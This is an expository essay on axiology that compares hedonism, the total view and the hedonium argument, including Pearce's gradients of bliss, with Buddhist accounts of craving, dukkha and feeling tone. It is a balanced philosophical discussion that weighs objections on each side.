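# What Makes a Future Valuable: Maximising Conscious Experience, Contemplative Traditions and Phenomenology

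## The question and the terms it needs

What makes a future valuable is a question in axiology, the branch of ethics concerned with which things are good or bad and how outcomes rank. Many axiologists answer that a future is good because of the conscious experiences of the beings who live in it. Some add that there should be as much good experience as possible. Buddhist, Hindu and Christian contemplatives and the European philosophers of the phenomenological movement have also written at length about valuable experience, and their descriptions often differ from the axiologists' and from each other's.

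Two imagined futures show where the disagreement starts. In one, a vast civilisation of machines keeps making discoveries, but none of the machines feels anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, describes a mind of this kind in *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. The other future contains bliss and little else. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how hard a near-best future would be to reach, includes a version in which "happiness machines" fill the world, living in bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth.

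The first future seems to lack anyone for whom things could go well or badly. Yudkowsky thinks such a universe might as well not exist, though he is not sure a mind like that is possible. It is harder to say what the second future lacks. It is missing almost everything of value if knowledge, friendship and beauty are good in themselves, but nothing if only pleasant and unpleasant experience counts. Someone who holds the latter view may regard a future of striving, friendship and art as wasteful, because the same resources could have supported more bliss. Forethought notes that these theories have fairly similar practical implications today, since money, education and health tend to help people on any of them. The implications diverge once a civilisation can design new kinds of beings.

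### Experience, value and welfare

A being has phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience, when there is something it is like to be that being. Smelling coffee and having a headache are examples of subjective experience. A cook feels the warmth of a kitchen, while a thermostat, on most people's view, only registers it. In dreamless sleep the cook feels nothing, but she keeps the capacity to feel, and philosophers still count her as a conscious being for many purposes.

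Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. In *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?*, Andrew Lee (2018) gives the pleasure of eating sushi as an example of positive valence and the pain of a stomachache as an example of negative valence. He treats valence and value as separate concepts, though he assumes they go together. The distinction matters because people can agree about how an experience feels and still disagree about its value. Everyone can agree that a sadist enjoys whipping a victim, for example, but some philosophers deny that the enjoyment has any value.

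Money has instrumental value because people want it for what it buys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) traces a chain from money to a latte, and from the latte to a caffeine high. Many philosophers argue that such a chain must end in something that is good for its own sake, and so has intrinsic value. Pleasure is the usual candidate, since a person who is asked why she wants to enjoy her afternoon may have no further reason to give.

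Welfare is how well a life or a moment goes for the one who lives it. A week's rest, for example, raises the welfare of an exhausted nurse. In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee (2025) separates the question of what makes a being better or worse off from the question of why some things, such as people and dogs, can fare well or badly at all, when others, such as stones, cannot. Much of what follows depends on this distinction. It sounds odd to ask whether a houseplant has a life worth living, or whether you are doing better than McDonald's, and Lee takes this oddness as evidence that plants and corporations do not have welfare in the full sense. People do speak of what is good for a plant, but there is a dispute over whether they mean the same thing as when they speak of what is good for a person.

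An axiology is a theory of what is good and bad and of how outcomes rank. If a town can afford either a library or a swimming pool, an axiology would determine which outcome is better, all things considered. Whether the council has a duty to bring about the better outcome is a separate question. Hurka (2014) observes in *Value Theory* that many events result from nobody's choice, so they cannot be right or wrong, but they can still be good or bad. The pain of a deer caught in a landslide is a plausible example.

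Hedonism is the view that pleasant experience is the only intrinsic good for a being and unpleasant experience the only intrinsic bad. A hedonist can value a friendship highly, but only for the enjoyment and comfort it brings and the misery it prevents. Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, accepted the consequence that push-pin, a simple game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, later hedonists have replied that poetry nearly always gives more, because its pleasures last longer and lead to others.

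Experientialism is the view that only what affects a being's conscious experience can affect its welfare. It is broader than hedonism, which is one form of it, because it leaves open whether pleasure is all that counts. If a colleague mocks you behind your back, but you never find out and nobody treats you any differently, an experientialist will say that you are no worse off. Aidan Mackenzie, who mapped these positions for the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, sets out the steps from experientialism to hedonism. One must add that the felt quality of experience is what gives it value, then that a single quality does so, and then that the quality is pleasure. Someone could stop at any step and hold, for example, that novelty, fulfilment and aesthetic experience each make a moment valuable in their own way. It would even be coherent, if hard to believe, to hold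 that the experience of the colour pink is the only good.

Writers define experientialism differently. The strict definition comes from the philosopher Gwen Bradford, whom Veit quotes in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* Lee uses a looser one, on which every welfare good must at least partly consist of experience. If two gallery visitors have exactly alike experiences, but one is looking at a real Vermeer and the other at a perfect forgery, the strict definition implies that the visit must be worth the same to both. On Lee's definition, an experientialist could say that only the first visitor has the good of appreciating a real work of art, because that good requires the real painting as well as the experience.

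### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say that experience is what matters may be making any of three claims. They may mean that value requires consciousness, so a world without it contains nothing good or bad. They may mean that value consists in a certain kind of experience, such as pleasure or inner peace. Or they may mean that we should produce as much value as possible, whatever it consists in. Enthusiasts for the future of happiness machines typically accept all three claims, but a person can find the future of unfeeling machines empty without accepting them all.

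The history of utilitarianism encourages the mistake because Bentham and his successors combined hedonism with the claims that one should always bring about the best consequences and that the best consequences are those with the greatest total good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks their theory into eleven claims and notes that most pairs are logically independent, so a person can consistently accept some and reject others.

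Someone can accept that value requires consciousness without thinking that value consists in experience. They may believe, for example, that a life goes well when the person's desires come true, including desires about things the person never learns of. On this view, if a mother wants her son to be safe at sea and he is, her life goes better even if no news reaches her. A stone has no welfare on this view, because it has no experience.

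Lee tests the combination with a harder case, in which desire is so undemanding that thermostats and bacteria have it. One can still hold that only conscious beings benefit when their desires are satisfied. Lee does not believe this theory, but he finds nothing incoherent in it, and he compares it to the relation between mass and weight. Mass determines what an object weighs, yet an object under no gravitational force has mass but no weight. Similarly, a thing might have satisfied desires but no welfare. Philosophers who define a welfare subject as anything that can have welfare goods will reject the comparison, but they need an argument for that definition.

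Even though value needs consciousness, it does not follow that consciousness is the source of that value. Most goods in human life also need atoms, as Lee remarks, and nobody thinks that being made of atoms is ethically significant. It also does not follow that consciousness is good in itself. In a 2018 paper, Lee compares two worlds, each with one creature in it. The first creature experiences only slight brightness, which is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The second is always in dreamless sleep. If consciousness were good in itself, the first world would be better, but Lee finds it hard to see why it should be. Others disagree, including Thomas Nagel, who thinks that experience itself adds something positive to a life even when its contents are bad. Both sides can agree that without consciousness there would be no pleasure, and so none of the value that pleasure has.

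Lee's theory is only about welfare. Someone who thinks an unseen landscape has value in itself, without being good for anybody, can agree with everything Lee says about welfare and still deny that all value requires consciousness.

The claim about amounts is also separate. A person might be convinced that peaceful experience is the only good and still see no reason to create more beings to have it. She might think it is enough to bring about a good outcome rather than the best one, which philosophers call satisficing. She might also think that we should respond to some goods in ways other than producing them. Hurka describes the view that life has intrinsic value, and that we have a duty to promote it and a separate, stronger duty not to destroy it. On that view, it is wrong to kill one innocent person even to save five, because the killer fails to respect the value of life.

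A maximiser can value more than experience. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore counted beauty and knowledge as goods alongside pleasure, and held that we ought to produce the greatest sum of these goods.

### The total view

Identifying the greatest amount of welfare requires a way to add it up. The simplest is the total view, on which an outcome's value is the sum of the welfare in it. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, expresses this as the number of people multiplied by their average welfare. Suppose zero represents a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. A world of 100 people at level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5 then both have a value of 1,000, so they are equally good on the total view. Adding one more person at level 5 to the larger world raises its value to 1,005. This makes it the better world on this view,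 though everyone in it is only half as well off as the people in the smaller one.

On this view, we can improve a world by making lives better or by adding good lives, and the same gain in welfare counts equally either way. If instead only average welfare counts, the smaller world is better, because its average is 10 and the larger world's is 5. On person-affecting views, we have no reason to add happy lives except for the sake of people who already exist.

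Derek Parfit's wording of the principle leaves open what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* takes from him the formula that the best outcome is the one with the "greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living". A hedonist can read "whatever" as pleasure, and someone who prizes friendship can read it as friendship. Parfit also saw that, under this principle, a world of lives barely worth living will outrank any world of excellent lives if it contains enough people. He called this the repugnant conclusion, and it remains the best-known objection to the total view.

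The total view ranks outcomes, and it guides action only if we add that we ought to bring about the highest-ranked one. Even then, the largest possible population is not necessarily the best, since crowding a planet may lower everyone's welfare by more than the newcomers add.

### Where the other accounts come from

A contemplative tradition is a line of teaching, usually religious, whose members train attention through practices such as meditation or silent prayer and pass on accounts of what the practices reveal. Phenomenology is a philosophical movement that Edmund Husserl founded in Germany at the start of the twentieth century, whose members try to describe experience carefully as people live it before explaining it. English-speaking philosophers often use "phenomenology" to mean the felt quality of an experience, as Mackenzie does, without implying a connection with Husserl. In the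 empirical study of experience through reports, researchers ask people to describe or rate their experiences and compare the answers with one another and often with measurements of the brain or behaviour.

*Types of Utilitarianism*, from the same textbook, explains that classical utilitarians combine hedonism with the total view. Some of their successors conclude that an ideal future would contain as much hedonium as possible. Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. Buddhist teachers say that ordinary life is unsatisfactory because of craving, the felt need for present experience to be different, and they look for what is good in release from it. According to Lukas Gloor's tranquilism, a modern theory, a moment of experience is as good as it can be if and only if it contains no craving. Aristotle, and many religious contemplatives after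 him, placed the highest good in contemplating the highest reality, while some traditions place it in pure awareness, an experience of being aware with little or no other content. Franz Brentano, Husserl and Max Scheler held, in different ways, that feeling can put us in touch with values, much as sight does with colours and shapes.

Other philosophers doubt that experience is so central. Pluralists about welfare accept that pleasure is good but argue that other things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good too. They often appeal to the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any experience she liked. In *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity*, Bradford (2023) goes further and challenges the assumption that only conscious beings can have welfare. She argues that philosophers have tacitly accepted this assumption and are not entitled to it without a compelling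 rationale.

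## The case for maximising pleasant experience

Almost any law helps some people and hurts others, and Jeremy Bentham wanted to give lawmakers a common measure for these effects. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he proposed counting the pleasures and pains that a law would cause. A pleasure counts for more if it is stronger, lasts longer, is more certain, will come sooner, or tends to lead to further pleasures. The legislator then adds up the results for everyone the law affects. It does not matter whose pleasure it is, so a duke's enjoyment of his deer park counts for no more than his gardener's equally strong and lasting enjoyment of a pipe.

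Bentham thought that nobody could prove such a basic principle, and he gave little argument that pleasure is the only thing that counts. Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher, gave more in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He defined pleasure broadly, as any feeling that the person having it apprehends as desirable at the time, so it includes quiet contentment as well as the enjoyment of a feast. People also seek knowledge, virtue and beauty for their own sake, but Sidgwick argued that when we reflect calmly on why these are worth having, we can justify them only by the happiness they bring to some sentient being.

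*Some hedonist intuitions*, an essay on a utilitarian blog, starts from Sidgwick's thought that a universe without sentience would contain nothing of value. Its author goes further, holding that if nobody ever experiences a difference between two states of the world, neither is morally better. The author grants that value could depend on consciousness without consisting in it, but replies that if we can never have one thing without another, that is some evidence that they are the same, though Lee's remark about atoms suggests this evidence is weak.

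Two of the essay's cases support hedonism more strongly. In the first, a man draws "left" or "right" from a hat each morning, and for the rest of the day he does not care about pain on that side of his body. One day he draws "right" and chooses a burn from a hot iron on his right side over a pinprick on his left. The burn hurts him as much as it would hurt anyone, so this seems a terrible choice, even though his desires favour it. This is a problem for the theory that a person's life goes well when their desires are fulfilled. The author adds that convincing examples of things that matter whether or not we want them almost always involve pleasure or pain.

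The second case targets theories that count friendship as a further good. A man reads a birthday card from a friend that contains some hurtful remarks, but he knows the friend meant well. Appreciating this takes away the hurt without giving him any joy, and the card gives him a papercut. If appreciating a friend is good in itself, he may still be better off for having read the card, which the author finds absurd. But many people would say that a friend's kindness is worth a papercut. Pluralists can also accept the lesson of the hat, since they agree that pain is bad. So these cases help hedonism more against desire theories than against pluralism.

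### Knowing that pleasure is good by having it

Some hedonists try to avoid a contest of intuitions by arguing that we know about pleasure's value in a way that we know about no other. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu (2024), in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, argues that we should give up every moral belief except the belief that pleasure is good and whatever follows from it. A shorter version, in Sinhababu's *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, has three premises:

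1. A way of forming beliefs is as reliable as its beliefs are likely to be true.
2. Looking inward at what an experience is like is a reliable way of forming beliefs, including the belief that pleasure is good.
3. No other way of forming moral beliefs is reliable on its own.

He concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

The first premise is only a definition of reliability. If a process has produced 1,000 beliefs and 954 of them are true, someone who knows only that a belief came from this process should give it a 95.4% chance of being true.

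To support the second premise, Sinhababu compares pleasure to the experience of looking at a lemon. He argues that we can tell pleasure is good by attending to it, just as we can tell that the experience of yellow is bright. He admits that he occasionally doubts this, and that he then eats or drinks something pleasant and becomes convinced again. He claims only that introspection is about as trustworthy as eyesight, not that it is infallible. If it is reliable about the brightness of colours and the loudness of sounds, he thinks we should expect it to be reliable about pleasure too.

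The argument for the third premise relies mainly on moral disagreement. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a small episode in a happy ending. Many societies have thought genocide permissible or even required. When two people contradict each other about an objective moral question, at least one is mistaken, so this long history of disagreement must include many false beliefs. The processes that produce most moral beliefs must therefore be unreliable. Sinhababu adds that evolution shaped our moral sense to help our ancestors survive. Knowing what they were experiencing probably helped them survive, but there is no obvious reason why true moral beliefs would have.

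People have disagreed about pleasure too, and some have thought sexual pleasure bad in itself. Sinhababu blames disgust and guilt, which can overpower what people would otherwise learn through introspection. A defender of fairness could similarly blame greed when people deny that fairness is valuable. Sinhababu can answer that introspection has a record of success on other subjects, and he challenges his opponents to find a moral faculty with a similar record. The challenge is reasonable, but it assumes that success in judging brightness by introspection is good evidence that people can judge goodness the same way, and critics dispute that goodness is like brightness in this respect.

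Having no good evidence for other values is also different from having evidence that there are none. Sinhababu says that his hedonism involves doubting other moral facts, not rejecting them. He appeals to simplicity to identify goodness with pleasure, noting that chemists concluded water is H2O without testing all the water in the world. Someone planning a future who replaced every friendship with bliss would be assuming that friendship has no value of its own, which the argument from disagreement does not settle.

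### Goodness as a felt quality

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, makes the stronger claim that goodness is the way pleasure feels, rather than a further property that pleasure has. She developed the idea in her doctoral dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (Hewitt 2008), written before she took the name Rawlette.

Rawlette first claims that the experiences of enjoying a hot bath, a joke and a friend's success all share a felt quality, however much they differ otherwise. She asks us to imagine a scientist listing every quality in human experience. The scientist can name the colours and smells, but can describe this quality only as "good" or "positive". Rawlette calls it "ought-to-be-ness" in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things*. According to her, we acquire our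 concept of intrinsic goodness from feeling this quality, much as we acquire the concept of red from seeing red things. If that is right, an experience with this quality is intrinsically good by definition.

Pain seems to be a difficulty for Rawlette's view. Patients on morphine often report that they still feel a pain but no longer mind it. The philosophers Sharon Street and Christine Korsgaard hold that pain is bad only because we respond to it in a certain way, and Korsgaard points out that lying down and relaxing can make pain less horrible although the sensations stay the same. Rawlette replies that pain normally includes both a sensation, such as burning or throbbing, and a feeling of badness, and that morphine removes only the feeling of badness.

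Rawlette also cites Paul Brand, who spent years building artificial warning systems for people with leprosy. They could not feel pain in their hands and feet, so he gave them gloves and socks with sensors that signalled when they were harming themselves. The patients noticed the signals and carried on anyway. When Brand's team made the warning cause pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, patients switched the system off. Rawlette concludes that a warning has to feel bad to motivate us. The story suggests that unpleasantness is more than information about damage. But Street and Korsgaard could accept that unpleasantness is a real feeling and still deny that it is bad independently of our attitude to it.

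### From "feels good" to "is good"

Someone who says that a bath feels good may only be describing the feeling, as she might call a pain sharp. When she says that the feeling is good, she means that it is worth having or bringing about. Sinhababu and Rawlette both need to infer the second statement from the first.

G. E. Moore thought that "good" could not be defined as "pleasant", because we can seriously ask whether pleasure is good but not whether pleasant things are pleasant. Hewitt answers that the first question only seems open because "good" has several meanings. A child may like the taste of cough medicine so much that he drinks the whole bottle, and then his pleasure is bad overall, though good in itself. A torturer's pleasure is a sign of a dreadful character, and our horror at that character distracts us from how the pleasure feels. Hewitt thinks that if we set aside consequences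 and character, nobody can coherently deny that pleasure is good to some extent.

This makes it hard for her to account for what some ascetics say. She can make sense of an ascetic who says that pleasure is always bad if he means that something else always outweighs its goodness. But if he means that pleasure is not good at all, she has to say that he is contradicting himself. Yet he seems to understand the question and may know the feeling well, so it is easier to believe that he is wrong about pleasure than that he has misused a word.

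The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more general objection in 2022. He imagines a hedonist talking to a nihilist, who thinks nothing has value. The nihilist agrees that pleasure has a special feel, and that people are directly aware of this feel and cannot be mistaken about it. He still sees no reason to believe that anyone ought to promote pleasure, because everything he has accepted is a description of an experience.

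Carlsmith then considers what goodness might be. If it is something beyond the facts of nature, knowing a feeling perfectly would not make us aware of its goodness, because our pleasures would feel exactly the same if goodness belonged to eating bricks instead. If goodness is one of the facts of nature, we have to find out which one the word "good" refers to, and attending closely to pleasure does not tell us. He says Rawlette's argument relies on her definition of goodness, and that our direct awareness of pleasure does little to help us judge whether the definition is correct.

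Sinhababu has another argument that could meet this objection, because it does not start from introspection. He sketches it in *Naturalistic Arguments* and takes the same position in a later paper, *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*. He proposes that something is good if everyone capable of moral feeling should be pleased about it. He holds that feelings represent the world, as sight does, so a person should have a feeling when it is accurate. What pleases people differs between cultures, so pleasure can represent the same thing for everyone only if it represents by resemblance, as a quotation resembles the words it quotes. Since pleasure resembles pleasure, he concludes that pleasure is what everyone should be pleased about. A critic can object that relief at a friend's recovery might be accurate simply because the recovery is good, whether or not the recovery resembles relief.

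Carlsmith's objection does not refute hedonism, as he acknowledges. He grants that our convictions about pleasure, and especially pain, are unusually strong. But if strength of conviction is the evidence, then convictions about autonomy or friendship are evidence too, and the hedonist has to weigh them rather than rule them out in advance.

### From pleasure to hedonium

A hedonist might care only about her own pleasure. To reach the utilitarian conclusion, she must also accept that everyone's pleasure counts equally and that a greater total is better. Sidgwick accepted both claims. He held that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe, and that a population should grow as long as total happiness rises, even if the average falls.

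Hewitt tries to derive both claims from the nature of the feeling. When we are in pain, she says, it seems to us that anyone who could help ought to, and nothing in the feeling singles out a particular person who should act. She allows that other people's introspection may differ. Sinhababu would not argue this way, because he thinks we can't learn from introspection how anyone should act. He argues instead that if another person has exactly the experience I am having, hers must have the same intrinsic properties as mine, including its goodness.

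Hewitt argues that we should add up the value of experiences because value is a concrete thing in the world. Each new pleasant experience adds its value to the total, just as each new baby adds one human being to the population. She thinks anyone who wants to combine values differently must point to a further fact that supports doing so, and she knows of none.

Suppose a civilisation can design minds and has a fixed stock of energy and matter. As an illustration with invented numbers, it could run 1 million rich minds, with friendships, memories and plans, each feeling 5 units of pleasure an hour. Or it could use the same stock to run 100 million simple minds, each feeling a steady 1 unit an hour and doing little else.

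| Use of the stock | Minds | Pleasure per mind per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rich | 1 million | 5 | 5 million |
| Half and half | 0.5 million rich, 50 million simple | 5 and 1 | 52.5 million |
| All simple | 100 million | 1 | 100 million |

The simple minds produce twenty times as much pleasure in total because a rich mind uses a hundred times the resources of a simple one but feels only five times the pleasure. If a mind uses *c* units of resources and feels *p* units of pleasure an hour, a stock of *R* units of resources yields *R* × *p*/*c* units of pleasure an hour, so the planner should choose the design with the highest ratio of pleasure to resources. For the totals to be equal, each rich mind would have to feel 100 units an hour, or each simple mind would have to use so many resources that the stock supported only 5 million of them.

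The half-and-half row shows why hedonium is uniform. Any resources given to rich minds would yield more pleasure in simple ones, so a planner who cares only about the total has no reason to keep any rich minds. If another design yields still more pleasure from the same resources, she should switch to it, and keep switching until she arrives at hedonium. Friendship takes resources, because friends have to remember and understand each other. Repeating a single moment of triumph, without the years of effort that led up to it, might take far fewer.

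Doubt about whether simple minds feel anything makes little difference to the comparison. If there is only a 10% chance that they do, their expected total is 10 million units an hour, still twice what the rich minds produce. The chance has to fall below 5% before the rich minds have the higher expected total. Counting other goods doesn't help the rich minds much either. If friendship and knowledge have value of their own, they must add 95 units an hour to each rich mind's 5 before the two futures are equal.

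The weakest assumption is that pleasure takes so few resources to produce. Strong pleasure may require memory, a sense of self or an interest in the world, in which case the best design for pleasure might look much like a person. Nobody knows how to build either kind of mind, so nobody knows how much pleasure each would produce from the same resources. But a hedonist cannot promise that the comparison will favour anything like a human life, because she values such lives only if nothing that uses fewer resources gives as much pleasure.

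### Pearce's gradients of bliss

David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Nick Bostrom in 1998, argues that we should use technology to abolish suffering. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (Pearce, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of blissful future. In one, all accessible matter becomes utilitronium, also called hedonium, and feels the same maximum bliss all the time. In the other, minds still have better and worse moments, but even the worst are richer than anything people feel today.

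The second kind depends on differences in pleasure, which can carry information even if every level is pleasant. If human experience now runs from −10 to +10 and a redesigned person's runs from +90 to +100, she might fall from 98 to 91 when she touches a hot stove. The drop would prompt her to move her hand, and her worst moment would still be far better than our best. Pearce thinks intelligence needs such contrasts. In his view, electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres is incompatible with critical insight because it is uniformly rewarding.

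We do not know whether a fall in pleasure would motivate people as strongly as pain does. Brand's patients ignored warnings that did not hurt, but this does not test Pearce's view. The warnings only gave information and did not make the patients' experience less pleasant, as a drop from 98 to 91 would.

Pearce has other reasons to favour gradients. People who hear about utilitronium tend to feel that the bliss would not be theirs, whereas a person with a higher range of feeling could keep her memories, values and most of her preferences. EA Forum's profile *David Pearce* stresses that his project is compatible with many different values, because it leaves open what people are happy about. Gradients could also last, because minds that respond to their surroundings could maintain the universe they live in. He expects selection to work against minds in constant ecstasy, because that ecstasy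 is not about anything.

He nevertheless takes the argument for uniform bliss seriously. People rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long, or that they lose their sense of self during it. If a far more intense bliss were available without end, he asks, why should anyone want it to stop? To him, a classical utilitarian seems committed to converting all reachable matter to produce such bliss, using self-copying probes that spread at close to the speed of light. This expansion is the "shockwave" of his title. It may be centuries or millennia away, but a utilitarian must not discount pleasure because it comes later. A negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, has no such duty and can stop once suffering has gone.

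Pearce offers a compromise in which the shockwave starts outside the region where people live and leaves them an island of intelligent bliss. He suggests that most people today would be indifferent if someone turned a rock on the far side of the moon into utilitronium. In the invented example, a planner who reserves 1% of the stock for rich minds keeps 10,000 of them and gets 99.05 million units an hour instead of 100 million, a drop of less than 1%. A strict maximiser must still count that as a loss, and Pearce himself calls the compromise theoretically inelegant.

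### Monotony, persons and what people care about

A universe of hedonium sounds dreadful to most people. It would repeat one experience endlessly, might contain nobody we would recognise as a person, and would leave out love, discovery, humour and nearly everything else people now live for.

Hedonists reply that boredom, loneliness and grief for what one lacks are all unpleasant, so a mind in perfect bliss feels none of them. Someone who prefers a varied concert to one song played all evening expects to tire of the song. Suppose instead that the song delights her as much the last time as the first. Variety would then give her no extra pleasure, and a hedonist will suspect that anyone who still prefers the varied concert is imagining boredom that the example rules out.

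This is a good answer to the charge that hedonium would be dull for those in it. But some critics object that a future with a single experience is poorer than a varied one even if no one in it notices, just as a library with a million copies of one novel is a poor library however good the novel is. A utilitarian can also object to simply summing the valence of individuals' experiences. Alex Heyman (2021), in *Informational Utilitarianism*, traces a problem in standard total utilitarianism to this sum and modifies the theory while trying to preserve its virtues.

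Utilitarians can also make the complaint about persons. If we care about happiness because we care about the people and animals who have it, it seems backwards to replace them with whatever holds more happiness. A hedonist like Rawlette thinks the feeling itself has value, so who has it makes no difference to her total. She can add that the future minds would not be worse off for lacking a human sort of life, since they would never have had one, but this does not explain why we should prefer to create them.

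In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Rawlette admits that machines that do nothing but feel pleasure at first seem morally repugnant to her. She suspects that human intuition cannot grasp so much value, and that the best state of the world may be one we would dislike. Her host, Rob Wiblin, instead recalls his best experience, imagines a server farm producing a million times as much pleasure, and thinks that we would have won. But he notices that his response is stronger when he pictures a being who can say how wonderful it feels than when he pictures a row of ordinary computers.

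The way we picture hedonium probably distorts our judgement in both directions. If we picture computers, we can easily forget that there would be any feeling, and Carlsmith, who is not a hedonist, warns against scorning a pleasure that might seem sublime and boundless from the inside. Picturing a talking, grateful being makes it easy to imagine personality and companionship that hedonium may lack. Forethought's 2025 description of happiness machines avoids some of this by mentioning both the bliss and what is missing. Readers who keep both in mind still disagree, depending on whether they think autonomy and growth matter apart from how they feel.

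Rawlette has not entirely settled the question. Wiblin asks her about a couple who are secretly separated and each live happily with a robot copy of the other. She is not sure that anything terrible has happened, given that neither ever finds out. But she is also strongly drawn to the idea that truly caring for another person has value beyond the pleasure it brings either of them. She treats this as a preference because she cannot see how we could know that such value exists, but she says this is where her theory is most likely to be wrong.

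## Buddhist accounts of what makes experience good

Hedonists judge an experience by how it feels. The Buddha, who taught in northern India around the fifth century BCE, paid more attention to how people respond to their feelings. In his view, people chase pleasant feelings and fight painful ones, and this habit causes dukkha, the suffering or unsatisfactoriness of ordinary existence. He taught that a person can end dukkha, and Buddhists call the state in which it has ended nirvana.

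The Pali Nikāyas, collections of discourses attributed to the Buddha and his disciples, preserve the early teaching and still form part of the core of Theravāda Buddhism, the main branch in Southeast Asia. Mahāyāna Buddhism, the other main branch, has further scriptures and its own philosophers. Calvin Baker, in *Buddhism and Utilitarianism* (2023), warns that Buddhist philosophers did not traditionally build ethical systems as Aristotle and Mill did. Modern scholars must reconstruct a theory of value from scattered remarks, and their results differ widely.

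### How dukkha arises

Indian Buddhists traced dukkha to a sequence that begins with ordinary perception. Stephen Harris (2014), in *Suffering and the Shape of Well-Being in Buddhist Ethics*, follows the sequence with the example of an apple:

1. The apple, a working eye and visual awareness come together. Buddhists call this meeting contact.
2. A feeling tone, or vedanā, follows. It is pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, and here it is pleasant.
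3. Craving for the apple arises. If the feeling had been unpleasant, the person would have felt aversion instead.
4. Craving grows into clinging, and the person sets about getting the apple. She may resent anyone else who claims it.

Vedanā is close to what philosophers call valence. It is simpler than emotions such as grief and jealousy, which come only after a person has reacted to the feeling. In the *Santaka Sutta*, published on Access to Insight, the Buddha says that feelings arise with contact and cease with it. Anyone with working senses will therefore keep having them, but craving does not have to follow. In *Contemplation of Feeling*, also on Access to Insight, the Theravāda monk Nyanaponika Thera therefore advises meditators to notice each feeling as pleasant, painful or neutral as soon as it arises, before it can turn into an unwholesome emotion.

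According to Buddhist philosophers, craving normally arises from a mistake about what exists. A person perceives only a stream of brief impressions, such as a colour, a smell and a taste, but she takes them for one lasting apple and herself for a lasting owner whom the apple could satisfy. Using the word "apple" for convenience is harmless, just as people can call a group of trees a forest without thinking that the forest is something besides the trees.

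The illusion of being a self also affects what a person notices. Baker describes it as living at the centre of one's own universe, where things matter according to how they affect oneself. Someone planning a Saturday picnic sees rain as ruining it, though a nearby farmer may be delighted. An awakened person, who has lost this illusion, still sees, tastes and even enjoys an apple, but does not crave it because they no longer expect lasting satisfaction from it.

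Buddhists distinguish three kinds of dukkha. Explicit suffering includes a stubbed toe and a moment of embarrassment. The suffering of change affects pleasures, which hurt us when they end. Conditioned suffering affects every experience of an unawakened person, even a neutral one, because each depends on causes that she does not control and could give way to pain at any moment. Harris compares it to working for a company that keeps threatening to fire you, which is unsatisfactory even on days when nothing happens.

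It may seem odd to fault a pleasure for ending. Love of All Wisdom's *Grappling with impermanence* (2020), an essay by the philosopher Amod Lele, repeats a reader's objection that a song's ending does not stop us from enjoying it. Some Buddhist authors seem open to this objection. In a second-century CE poem by Aśvaghoṣa, the young prince who will become the Buddha turns away from a roomful of courtesans, but says he would delight in them if old age, disease and death did not exist. Because his only complaint is that the pleasure will not last, a listener who does not mind knowing that a song will end has little reason to follow him.

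Other passages contain a complaint that does not depend on the ending. In one discourse the Buddha compares people who pursue sensual pleasure to a leper who scratches his sores and burns them over a pit of charcoal. The leper gets some relief, but his sores grow worse and he needs to scratch again. Harris takes this to mean that pleasure in a craving mind is itself a kind of suffering, whatever it leads to. Baker, in *Is Buddhism without rebirth 'nihilism with a happy face'?*, prefers a milder reading, on which craving makes even the sweetest experience slightly bitter, but the pleasure is still good. He points out that in the same discourse the Buddha grants such people "a certain measure of satisfaction and enjoyment". On either reading, the song is a problem only to the extent that the listener craves more than it can give.

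### Pain and the second arrow

In a discourse called *The Arrow*, the Buddha asks how a trained disciple differs from an ordinary person, given that both have pleasant, painful and neutral feelings. When an ordinary person is in pain, he grieves, laments and beats his breast. He feels mental pain as well as physical pain, as if he had been shot with one arrow and then another. The disciple feels only the physical pain, as if he had been shot once.

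Resisting pain also feeds the craving for pleasure. The ordinary person knows no escape from pain except sensual enjoyment, so he turns to it and becomes attached. The disciple knows another escape, so he does not need pleasure to distract him. He still feels pleasure and pain, but the Buddha describes him as "disjoined" from both.

In the Buddha's image of two arrows, the first is a painful feeling and the second is the person's distress about it. Rawlette divides pain differently, into a sensation and a feeling of badness. Because the first arrow is already painful, it is bad in itself for a hedonist, and the second only makes things worse.

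Buddhists have to decide whether the first arrow is bad too. Baker thinks it is not. On his interpretation, pain is bad because of our aversion to it. His examples are hard exercise and having blood taken, which cause everyone unpleasant sensations, though some people do not mind them and so do not suffer. These examples are not decisive, because a keen runner may also enjoy her own endurance, and this would make up for an unpleasantness that is still bad. The Buddha's comparison also suggests that the first arrow is bad, since most people would rather be hit by no arrows than by one.

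In Harris's description of the traditional classification, by contrast, unpleasant feeling itself counts as explicit suffering. The discourses describe the Buddha in pain from illness and from a splinter in his foot, so on this classification even he had some dukkha after his awakening. If dukkha requires aversion, he could have been in pain without dukkha. Baker's interpretation therefore fits better with the claim that a living person can be completely free of dukkha, but it implies that severe pain would not be bad for someone who did not resist it.

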